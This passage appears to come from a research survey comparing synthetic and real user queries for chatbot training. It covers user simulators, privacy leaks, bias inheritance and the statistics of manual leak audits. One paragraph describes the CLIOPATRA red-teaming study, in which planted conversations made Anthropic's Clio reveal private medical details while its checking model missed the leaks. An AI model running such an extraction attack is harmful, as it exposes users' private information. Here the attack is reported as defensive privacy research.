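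By their measure, 46% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were complete and natural, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80% for real users. The naturalness test is lenient because a conversation passes if any one of three detectors classifies it as real. The strictest detector gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average 9% chance of being real, and real conversations 96%.

### Whether the differences matter in training

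Chatbots trained on Magpie and SynthQuestions outscored one trained on WildChat in the earlier comparison, but the datasets differed in their answers as well as their queries. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) keeps WildChat's prompts but replaces the answers, and finds that the choice of answering model has "strong and unpredictable effects" on benchmark scores. Answers also mattered in *PersonaFactory*'s experiments with restyled user messages, where judges preferred the chatbot trained on newly generated answers to the one trained on the original answers in 57% to 60% of comparisons.

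SynthQuestions' creators also trained Llama 3 on only their 29,000 selected real requests. It scored 16.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.6 for 652,000 WildChat conversations and 18.9 for a million synthetic queries. The gain over WildChat may come from the selection or from the answers, since the creators had discarded the original answers. They also tried generating queries directly from real examples, without web documents or imagined situations. With 100,000 queries, leaving these out lowered the score from 15.6 to below 11, so real examples alone weren't enough to produce good synthetic queries.

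AlpacaEval 2 at least tests chatbots on real users' queries. Arena-Hard is less neutral, because SynthQuestions' seven criteria are adapted from the ones used to build it. A high Arena-Hard score shows that a chatbot can handle difficult, specific requests, the kind SynthQuestions was designed to contain.

Many developers combine real and synthetic queries, which seem to contribute different things. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented chatbot, tested the parts of its training mixture by removing them one at a time. Without WildChat's real conversations, performance fell slightly on most skills and most noticeably on AlpacaEval. Synthetic maths questions, written for a range of personas, substantially improved scores on two maths benchmarks.

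#### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter chatbot through simulated conversations, varying only the simulated user between copies. Two models scored each whole conversation, and the chatbot learned to get higher scores.

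They tested the trained chatbots on WildBench, which contains 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. They also asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with pairs of chatbots and choose the better reply at each turn. The table shows how often each trained chatbot beat the untrained one.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
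| Real opening message, then role-playing | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing with personas | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on WildChat | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Personas narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A larger role-playing model did not improve results significantly, while a larger WildChat-trained one raised the WildBench figure to 75.0%. WildBench somewhat favours the WildChat-trained simulator, because both draw on the same group of users. The human study does not have this problem, and it also found that the chatbot trained with role-playing was no better than the untrained one.

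The advantage depended on the task. On WildBench, training with the WildChat-based simulator instead of the basic role-playing one raised the share of requirements the chatbot met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In maths and coding there was no significant difference. Those tasks tend to have a correct answer, while a letter to a manager has to suit the person sending it. Synthetic queries are therefore probably good enough for much technical training but weaker for personal requests, which are also the ones users would most like to keep private. (Suh and colleagues limited their human study to writing tasks partly so that participants wouldn't paste in personal emails.)

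A synthetic test can hide the weakness. When a role-playing model played the user in the test, the chatbot trained with that model scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the WildChat simulator scored 88.7. When the WildChat simulator played the user, the first chatbot scored 72.9 and the second 82.5. A developer who uses the same model to generate the training conversations and the test could easily conclude that real users are unnecessary.

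#### Learning from what users say next

Logs also contain users' reactions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations without ratings or corrected answers. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot replies with a sentence, and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The method recomputes the probability of every token in the original answer as if the model had already seen the complaint. Each token then gets the score

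$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation so far, *yᵢ* is the token, *y*<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the part of the answer before it, and *o* is the user's next message. Tokens that become less likely after the complaint get a negative score, and training makes the model less inclined to produce them. If Wilk complained that her letter sounded like a threat to sue, the method could penalise the phrases responsible.

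The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 37.9 to 46.1 for the smaller Qwen3-4B, but the latter's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two Olmo 3 models gained about one point each on AlpacaEval. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, and reports that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8. These figures compare models before and after training, so they show that users' reactions are useful, but not that invented reactions would be worse.

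### The privacy cost of imitating users

Suh and colleagues' best simulator, UserLM-8b and UserLM-2.0 all became more realistic by learning from logs. A developer who uses such a model can truthfully say that every query is synthetic, but the model may have memorised real queries from those logs. Gul and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning on users' data risks "having models regurgitate private information", and recommend developing simulators together with privacy-aware training. The danger is greater for a company that trains a simulator on its private logs than for one that uses WildChat, which is already public.

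Yu and colleagues' private generator could be a starting point for a simulator of whole conversations, since chatbots trained on its queries did nearly as well as one trained on the real queries. But it learned only from users' opening messages. The simulator would have to learn from much more of each person's text, including complaints and corrections, so a strong privacy guarantee would probably be harder to achieve.

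### People and needs that generators miss

Synthetic queries misrepresent what people need as well as how they write. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares generated questions with ones collected in a survey before the launch of an information service for students. Survey respondents mostly wanted to check class schedules, confirm exam deadlines or submit forms. Nearly half of their questions required live information or a refusal to answer. The synthetic questions were spread over many more documents, so a system that always returned the same five popular pages would score 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones.

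*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* found a similar difference on the shopping site. Among the very short queries that the search engine could interpret, 62% named only a make or model. The generator wrote far more detailed requests for its invented shoppers than most real shoppers made. In both cases, the generator underrepresented people with simple requests.

Evidence about social groups is less direct, because most of it concerns invented people or survey answers instead of chatbot requests. Duan and colleagues cite research showing that populations invented by models can underrepresent groups, reproduce stereotypes and make people too similar. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reviews similar findings and adds that models depart from expected patterns when a persona combines traits that seldom occur together. A model given the persona of a retired woman who maintains Linux servers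 might therefore write requests that are wrong about the servers, the retirement or both. The stereotypes that misled Llama 3.3 in Zaman and Garimella's experiment could also distort synthetic queries if the model generating them shares those stereotypes.

Persona prompts can correct the demographic mix of synthetic users. Duan and colleagues weighted their invented users to match population statistics, and a developer could do the same for age, country or occupation. But the model still determines how each persona talks. *The Personality Trap* cites evidence that small changes in how a prompt introduces a persona can alter stereotyping considerably, particularly for marginalised groups. According to *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), studies that check personas against surveys report mixed results across demographic groups. Dialects are another gap. Naous and colleagues point out that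 non-native English speakers in Middle Eastern countries often phrase requests differently from Americans, but they leave simulating particular groups to later work.

A chatbot can inherit these biases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned models on real data mixed with varying proportions of biased generated data. The bias harmed performance on classification and writing tasks directly related to it. They tried three remedies, whose effectiveness depended on the task and the bias. Adding some real data won't necessarily remove the bias. For example, if 12% of real requests concern disability but only 4% of generated ones do, only 6% of requests in a mixture that is three-quarters synthetic will concern it, half the true share.

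### Logs are skewed too

The people in a dataset of real conversations may not be typical users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The figures below are for people active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
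| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. This may be because WildChat's free chatbots were on Hugging Face, which probably attracts more technical users. Nobody can check this directly, because the users are anonymous and their demographics unknown, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out. WildChat also contains many prompts that repeat a template for tasks such as translation, apparently sent by programs. Copilot has its own bias, because people reach it through a search engine, but it is a much more ordinary product.

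A synthetic dataset may be closer to ordinary use in some respects than a dataset of real queries. More than half of Magpie's queries are requests for information. Simple factual lookups made up between 49% and 62% of Copilot users' tasks, while their share in WildChat fell from 32% to 17% over the period studied. The studies define their categories differently, so this comparison is rough.

Real data isn't always more varied than synthetic data. *From Real to Synthetic* measures lexical diversity, roughly how far a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. Of the real datasets, WildChat scored 86.6, but LMSYS-Chat-1M scored only 59.9, below the synthetic datasets SynthQuestions (77.2) and Alpaca (64.1). *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares the traits that a model extracts from users' conversations. A random sample of WildChat users was not consistently more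 diverse than recent synthetic datasets. A selected group of 5,000 was much more diverse, so the random sample didn't capture the variety among WildChat users.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much collections of human conversations with chatbots differ. They removed the chatbots' answers and obvious markers, such as placeholders for names, and trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. When it had to choose between only two datasets, matching them by subject, purpose and length lowered its accuracy by only three to six percentage points. Simulators trained on different datasets also produced distinguishable conversations, and the choice of dataset changed how well the same chatbots appeared to perform.

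A simulator that imitates WildChat users convincingly may therefore imitate Copilot users poorly. Suh and Chang found that their classifier could help select training conversations that resemble a target group's, so a developer could correct some of the skew without generating synthetic queries. The developer could also generate more queries for people the logs leave out. Both methods require some real queries from those people, either to give the classifier a target or to check the generator's output.

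## What manual assessment can and cannot show

Before training on a dataset or publishing it, developers often have people read a sample and score it for leakage and bias. This works well for showing that a dataset is bad. If readers find real phone numbers in 20 of 200 queries, the dataset has a serious problem. A clean sample is much weaker evidence that a dataset is safe. The sample can miss leaks that are rare but still affect thousands of people, and some leaks and most biases are impossible to detect by reading one query at a time.

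### Defining a leak and a bias

Reviewers need a written rubric because they will otherwise disagree about what counts as a leak. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) provides one for Anthropic's usage-analysis tool. The rubric scores a text by how many people the text could describe.

| Score | Whom the text could identify |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One person or a small group |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community |
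| 3 | Someone among a few thousand people |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of outside information |
| 5 | Nobody |

A score of 3 or more is acceptable. Dorota Wilk's request would score 1. Without her name it would score 2, because it still names her employer, Pellworth Freight. Without the employer it might well score 4 and pass, although her colleagues could still recognise the payroll clerk with epilepsy. The scale also does not measure how sensitive the information is. A rubric for queries should therefore include a separate score for possible harm and specify whether the reader should think like a stranger or like a colleague.

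Examples of borderline cases help more than definitions. In their guide for annotators, Yu and colleagues treat "business CEOs" as harmless in a question about automation, but "Marketing Director" as sensitive in someone's work history. They also tell annotators not to try to identify the user. Zaman and Garimella found other borderline cases when they examined 200 messages by hand. For example, a first-person riddle discloses nothing about its writer, and a description of fear or detachment isn't a diagnosis.

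Readers checking for bias can judge directly whether a query contains a slur or a stereotype. They should also record details to count later, such as the apparent gender, age, country and job of the person in the query.

A strict rubric can miss some people's preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a dataset of 40 million pairs of ranked answers, had annotators follow predefined attributes and guidelines. This made their work more consistent, but the paper acknowledges that it may not fully capture minority preferences. A bias rubric written by people from one country could have the same problem.

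### Two samples and two readers

The developer should draw a random sample and a targeted sample. Every query is equally likely to be selected for the random sample, so the developer can use it to estimate how common leaks are in the whole dataset. The targeted sample comes from categories where leaks are more likely, such as translations, medical questions and letters, so readers find more leaks per hour.

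The developer has to report the two results separately. Suppose readers find six leaks in 300 queries drawn from risky categories, which make up 5% of a million-query dataset. This suggests a leak rate of 2% in those categories, or about 1,000 leaks, but it can't be used to estimate leaks in the other 950,000 queries.

Two people should score each query without seeing each other's scores. The share of queries on which they agree can be misleading, because two readers who rarely flag anything will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

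$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of queries on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags something. In the hypothetical results below, each pair of readers scores 200 queries.

| | Ana and Ben | Cara and Dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag the query | 6 | 0 |
| Only one flags it | 8 (four each) | 8 (four each) |
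| Neither flags it | 186 | 192 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | −0.02 |

Cara and Dev agree as often as Ana and Ben do, but they never flag the same query. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.58 conventionally counts as moderate agreement, which is a good reason to improve the rubric before reading more queries. If neither reader flags anything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Developers should therefore measure agreement on a sample with plenty of leaks and borderline cases.

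The readers, or a third person, then settle the disputes and add the difficult cases to the rubric. For each confirmed leak, the developer changes the details or removes the query, and searches the rest of the dataset for the same name, number or seed. The developer then needs a new random sample, because the old one has been cleaned and no longer represents the dataset.

The developer should publish the rubric, the sample sizes and sampling method, which languages the readers know, how closely they agreed with each other, what they found, and what the developer did in response. Outsiders need these details to judge how careful the manual assessment was.

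### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose readers find no leaks in a random sample of 200 queries from a dataset of a million. If a share *p* of all the queries contains a leak, the chance of drawing 200 clean ones is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. At 95% confidence, then, the dataset could still contain up to about 15,000 queries with leaks. When a sample has no leaks, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same upper limit for *p*.

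The calculation assumes that readers notice every leak in the sample. If they notice only a share *s*, the bound on *p* comes from

$$(1 - sp)^n = 0.05$$

where *n* is the number of queries they read. For readers who catch 80% of leaks, 200 apparently clean queries give a bound of about 1.9%. The table shows the bounds for larger samples and how long one person would need at a minute per query.

| Clean queries read | Possible leaks per million, if readers catch all | Possible leaks per million, if readers catch 80% | Reading time |
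| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 15,000 | 19,000 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 300 | 370 | 167 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 12 | 5,000 hours |

To show that the leak rate is no higher than one in 100,000, a reader therefore has to check about 300,000 queries and find no leaks. That takes about two and a half years of full-time reading, and a second reader doubles the work. Few developers will do this. Yet a rate of one in 100,000 still allows ten leaks in a million queries, so it isn't an extreme standard.

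To find out how many leaks readers catch, the developer can plant invented ones among the queries. Suppose the readers find 40 out of 50. The uncertainty in a proportion *p̂* measured on *n* items is commonly given by the 95% Wilson interval, which *When 1+1 ≠ 2* uses for its benchmark scores:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

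For 40 out of 50 leaks caught, the interval runs from 67% to 89%. If readers catch only 67% of leaks, the bound from 200 clean queries rises to 2.2%. A second reader helps, but a leak that one reader overlooks is often hard for the other to see too. Two readers who each catch 80% of leaks would therefore together catch less than the 96% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

### What automated screening adds

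Software can screen all one million queries before anyone reads them. Suppose a random sample of 200 was clean before screening, so that the dataset contains at most about 15,000 leaks. If the software finds 90% of them and the developer removes those, at most about 1,500 remain. This estimate depends on how well the software works on that dataset. OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught only 58% of personal details in short texts without contextual clues, and at that rate up to about 6,200 leaks would remain.

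Reading only the flagged queries doesn't reveal how many leaks the software missed. Yu and colleagues had people check 150 pieces of text that GPT-3.5 had flagged in each of six categories. For full names, only 20.7% of the flags were correct, with a Wilson interval of about 15% to 28%. This is a useful estimate of false alarms, but people did not check the text that GPT-3.5 had passed, so the check can't show what GPT-3.5 overlooked. To find out, a developer has to plant leaks or have people read queries that the software passed. If they read 200 of those and find no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate among passed queries is again 1.5%.

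Screening helps most with finding rare leaks to fix. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a model scanned the 40 million pairs and flagged about 28,000, or 0.07%, for personal information. People then checked a random sample at each level of sensitivity. A random sample of 200 pairs from the whole dataset would most likely have contained none of the flagged pairs.

### What dataset builders have checked

The best-documented manual checks of this kind are small, and most of them answer other questions.

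| Dataset or tool | What people read | What they judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | 200 generated tasks | Whether task, input and answer were valid |
| Chatbot Arena requests (Yu and colleagues) | 900 flagged pieces of text | Whether the flags were right |
| Donated ChatGPT histories (Zaman and Garimella) | 200 flagged messages | Whether a list of 20 kinds of personal information was complete |
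| Clio (Tamkin and colleagues) | 200 conversations | Whether the summaries were accurate |
| HumanTime-500 (*When 1+1 ≠ 2*) | All 500 questions | Whether they were plausible and the answers correct |

None of these checks estimates how many leaks are in a synthetic instruction dataset.

In the Self-Instruct review, 92% of the 200 sampled instructions described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct answer. All three parts were valid in 54% of the examples, with a Wilson interval of 47% to 61%, so the sample is large enough to estimate how often a flaw this common occurs. But the review had no question about privacy, so it can't support any claim about real people's information.

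Zaman and Garimella found no kind of disclosure outside their 20 categories in the 200 messages. If those messages were a simple random sample, up to 1.5% of the 428,865 flagged messages, or about 6,400, could still contain other kinds.

The procedure for HumanTime-500 was better than most because three people worked out the answers independently and then settled their disagreements. The paper recommends that anyone extending such a dataset screen it for names, addresses and phone numbers, add human review, and correct or withdraw harmful items. It also lists likely biases, such as too much weight on certain time zones and on English expressions. But it does not report how closely the three people's answers agreed, or the number of privacy leaks or biased questions.

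Other descriptions are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues applied "automatic and manual checks" to their synthetic social media profiles, which could mean anything from a full audit to a brief look. The scan for harmful content in *From Real to Synthetic* could miss personal information, such as a stranger's phone number in a polite request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that the builders of RewardBench, a test for reward models, validated their answer pairs by hand without explaining how.

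#### Clio's audits

Clio has had more privacy testing than any of the datasets above, though a model did most of it. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score samples from 5,000 conversations on the five-point scale. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, which counts as private, as did about 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations. None of the final descriptions, which each cover a group of similar conversations, scored below 4.

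The last result is less conclusive than the number 5,000 suggests, because Anthropic's analysts see the group descriptions and there are far fewer of those. If each group contained about 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, there were about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 still allows a rate of about 6%. (The paper elsewhere gives 25,000 conversations for its privacy tests. That would mean about 250 descriptions and a limit of 1.2%.)

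Tamkin and colleagues also tested the model that did the scoring. It correctly classified 98% of a set of 607 clean group descriptions and 630 to which people and models had added fictional private details. This is a good test, but added details may be easier to spot than natural ones. The paper doesn't report misses and false alarms separately. A model that wrongly flags 2% of clean texts would flag 2% of summaries even if none were private, which is more than the 1.5% this model flagged.

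In August 2026, Anthropic reported on an outside audit of Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, in which the auditors could not re-identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the audit did not consider people who can both add conversations and read the published results. They ran a copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real WildChat conversations, and added their own conversations designed to make it reveal private details. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats, and the model that checks Clio's output missed major leaks.

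Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring safeguards. The attack requires some knowledge of the target and worked less often among large numbers of conversations. Still, an audit of ordinary output can't show what happens when someone deliberately tries to cause a leak.

### What readers cannot see

Reading more queries won't solve every problem, because some of the necessary information isn't in the text. Other checks can supply part of it.

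| What readers can't tell | A check that can help | Main limit of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a plausible name is invented or memorised | Search the seeds, the training data and the web | Outsiders can't search private training data |
| Whether the generator can leak its training records | Plant canaries before training | The canaries must resemble real requests |
| Whether the dataset has too few people of some kind | Count queries by group | Someone has to assign people to groups |
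| Whether the generator treats groups differently | Use paired prompts that differ in one attribute | It tests only the attributes the developer chose |

A reader who sees the query about Marta Lind, the stock clerk with epilepsy, can tell that it describes a specific person but not whether she exists. A program can compare the query with every seed, by meaning as well as wording, and with the training data if that is public.

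Readers also can't tell whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. Canary tests provide much stronger evidence about a generator than a reader's impression that a query looks original. A membership inference test can provide some evidence about an individual record, but a weak result doesn't prove that the record was absent.

Queries that are harmless alone can also reveal personal information when combined. Zaman and Garimella's model inferred most users' countries from messages it had classified as containing no self-description. Readers who score messages one by one would also miss what the messages reveal together. If a dataset contains several queries from one person, or several synthetic ones made from one person's chats, somebody should read them together.

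#### Counting groups

Many biases consist of missing queries, which readers can't detect by judging each query on its own. In the earlier example, disability came up in 12% of real requests but only 4% of synthetic ones. A random sample of 200 synthetic requests would contain about eight that concern disability, and each might be good. Readers would find the problem only if they counted these requests and compared their share with the 12% in real requests. A count of eight has a Wilson interval of about 2% to 8%, which is well below 12%, so a sample of 200 is large enough to reveal this bias even though it is too small to rule out rare leaks.

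Averages can also hide the uniformity that Duan and colleagues mention in invented populations. A developer should compare the range of ages, jobs and needs in the invented population with that in real data, and look at combinations of traits, such as older women in technical jobs.

#### Changing one attribute

Paired prompts test whether the generator treats people differently. The developer might ask for 500 letters from a payroll clerk named Dorota and 500 from one named David with the same illness. If 300 of Dorota's letters ask for permission to stop driving but only 250 of David's do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though no single letter would look biased.

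Reading every query and counting every group may still miss a bias that a model can learn from the data. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes experiments that removed every text mentioning a target group, using a keyword filter and then a model that looked for indirect references. Models trained on the remaining text could still pick up a bias against the group from patterns across the dataset. To detect this, a developer can train a small model on the data and give it paired questions about different groups. This tests for the harm directly, but only for the groups and situations in the questions.

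### Who does the reading

Readers can miss personal information when they don't know the writer's language or culture. A reader in Britain, for example, might not realise that a surname reveals an Indian writer's caste. Software can also make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Zaman and Garimella ran their name-detection software only on English messages to avoid errors in other languages, although many of their donors wrote in Portuguese. Developers should match readers to the languages and countries in the dataset and report results for each of them, since a good average can hide poor results for a group whose queries the readers didn't understand.

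Some readers also habitually give the same answer. Peng and colleagues asked 104 people how realistic the team's synthetic profiles and images were, and 24% favoured one answer so strongly that they effectively failed to distinguish real images from generated ones. This was a public questionnaire, and trained staff would probably do better. But scoring hundreds of mostly clean queries is dull, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that reviewing conversations can be repetitive and distressing. Shorter shifts help, and leaks planted throughout the work can be used to check whether a reader's attention is slipping.

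#### Models as readers

Human readers get bored and cost far more than models. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a small model could read and summarise 100,000 conversations for $45. At that price, 300,000 conversations would cost $135, while people would need 5,000 hours to read them.

A model's errors in flagging leaks matter more when leaks are rare. Suppose a dataset of 300,000 queries contains three leaks and the model wrongly flags 1% of clean queries. Even if the model flagged all three leaks, people would have to read about 3,000 false alarms to find them. Models also miss leaks. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 failed to find all the personal information in over 20% of documents. Newer models are probably better, but a developer still has to measure how much they miss on its own data.

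A model judging bias may share the generator's assumptions, especially if both are the same model. Zaman and Garimella's model, for example, would undercount women. It is sensible to have a different model read everything, and have people check what it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

#### When the seeds are real

Manual assessment can itself expose private information. A reader has to see the real query to decide whether a synthetic one copies it, so a check meant to protect Wilk could expose her request to another contractor.

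Software can do much of the comparison without showing anyone the seeds. A developer could use a restricted system to run a checking model like the one Zeng and colleagues used in SAGE, and show readers only the synthetic query and a similarity score. Readers would still see any leak that the software missed.

It is hard to keep people from reading any of the original text, because someone has to check the software. Anthropic designed Clio to analyse conversations without people reading them, but people still read 200 users' conversations, with the metadata removed, to check whether its summaries were accurate.
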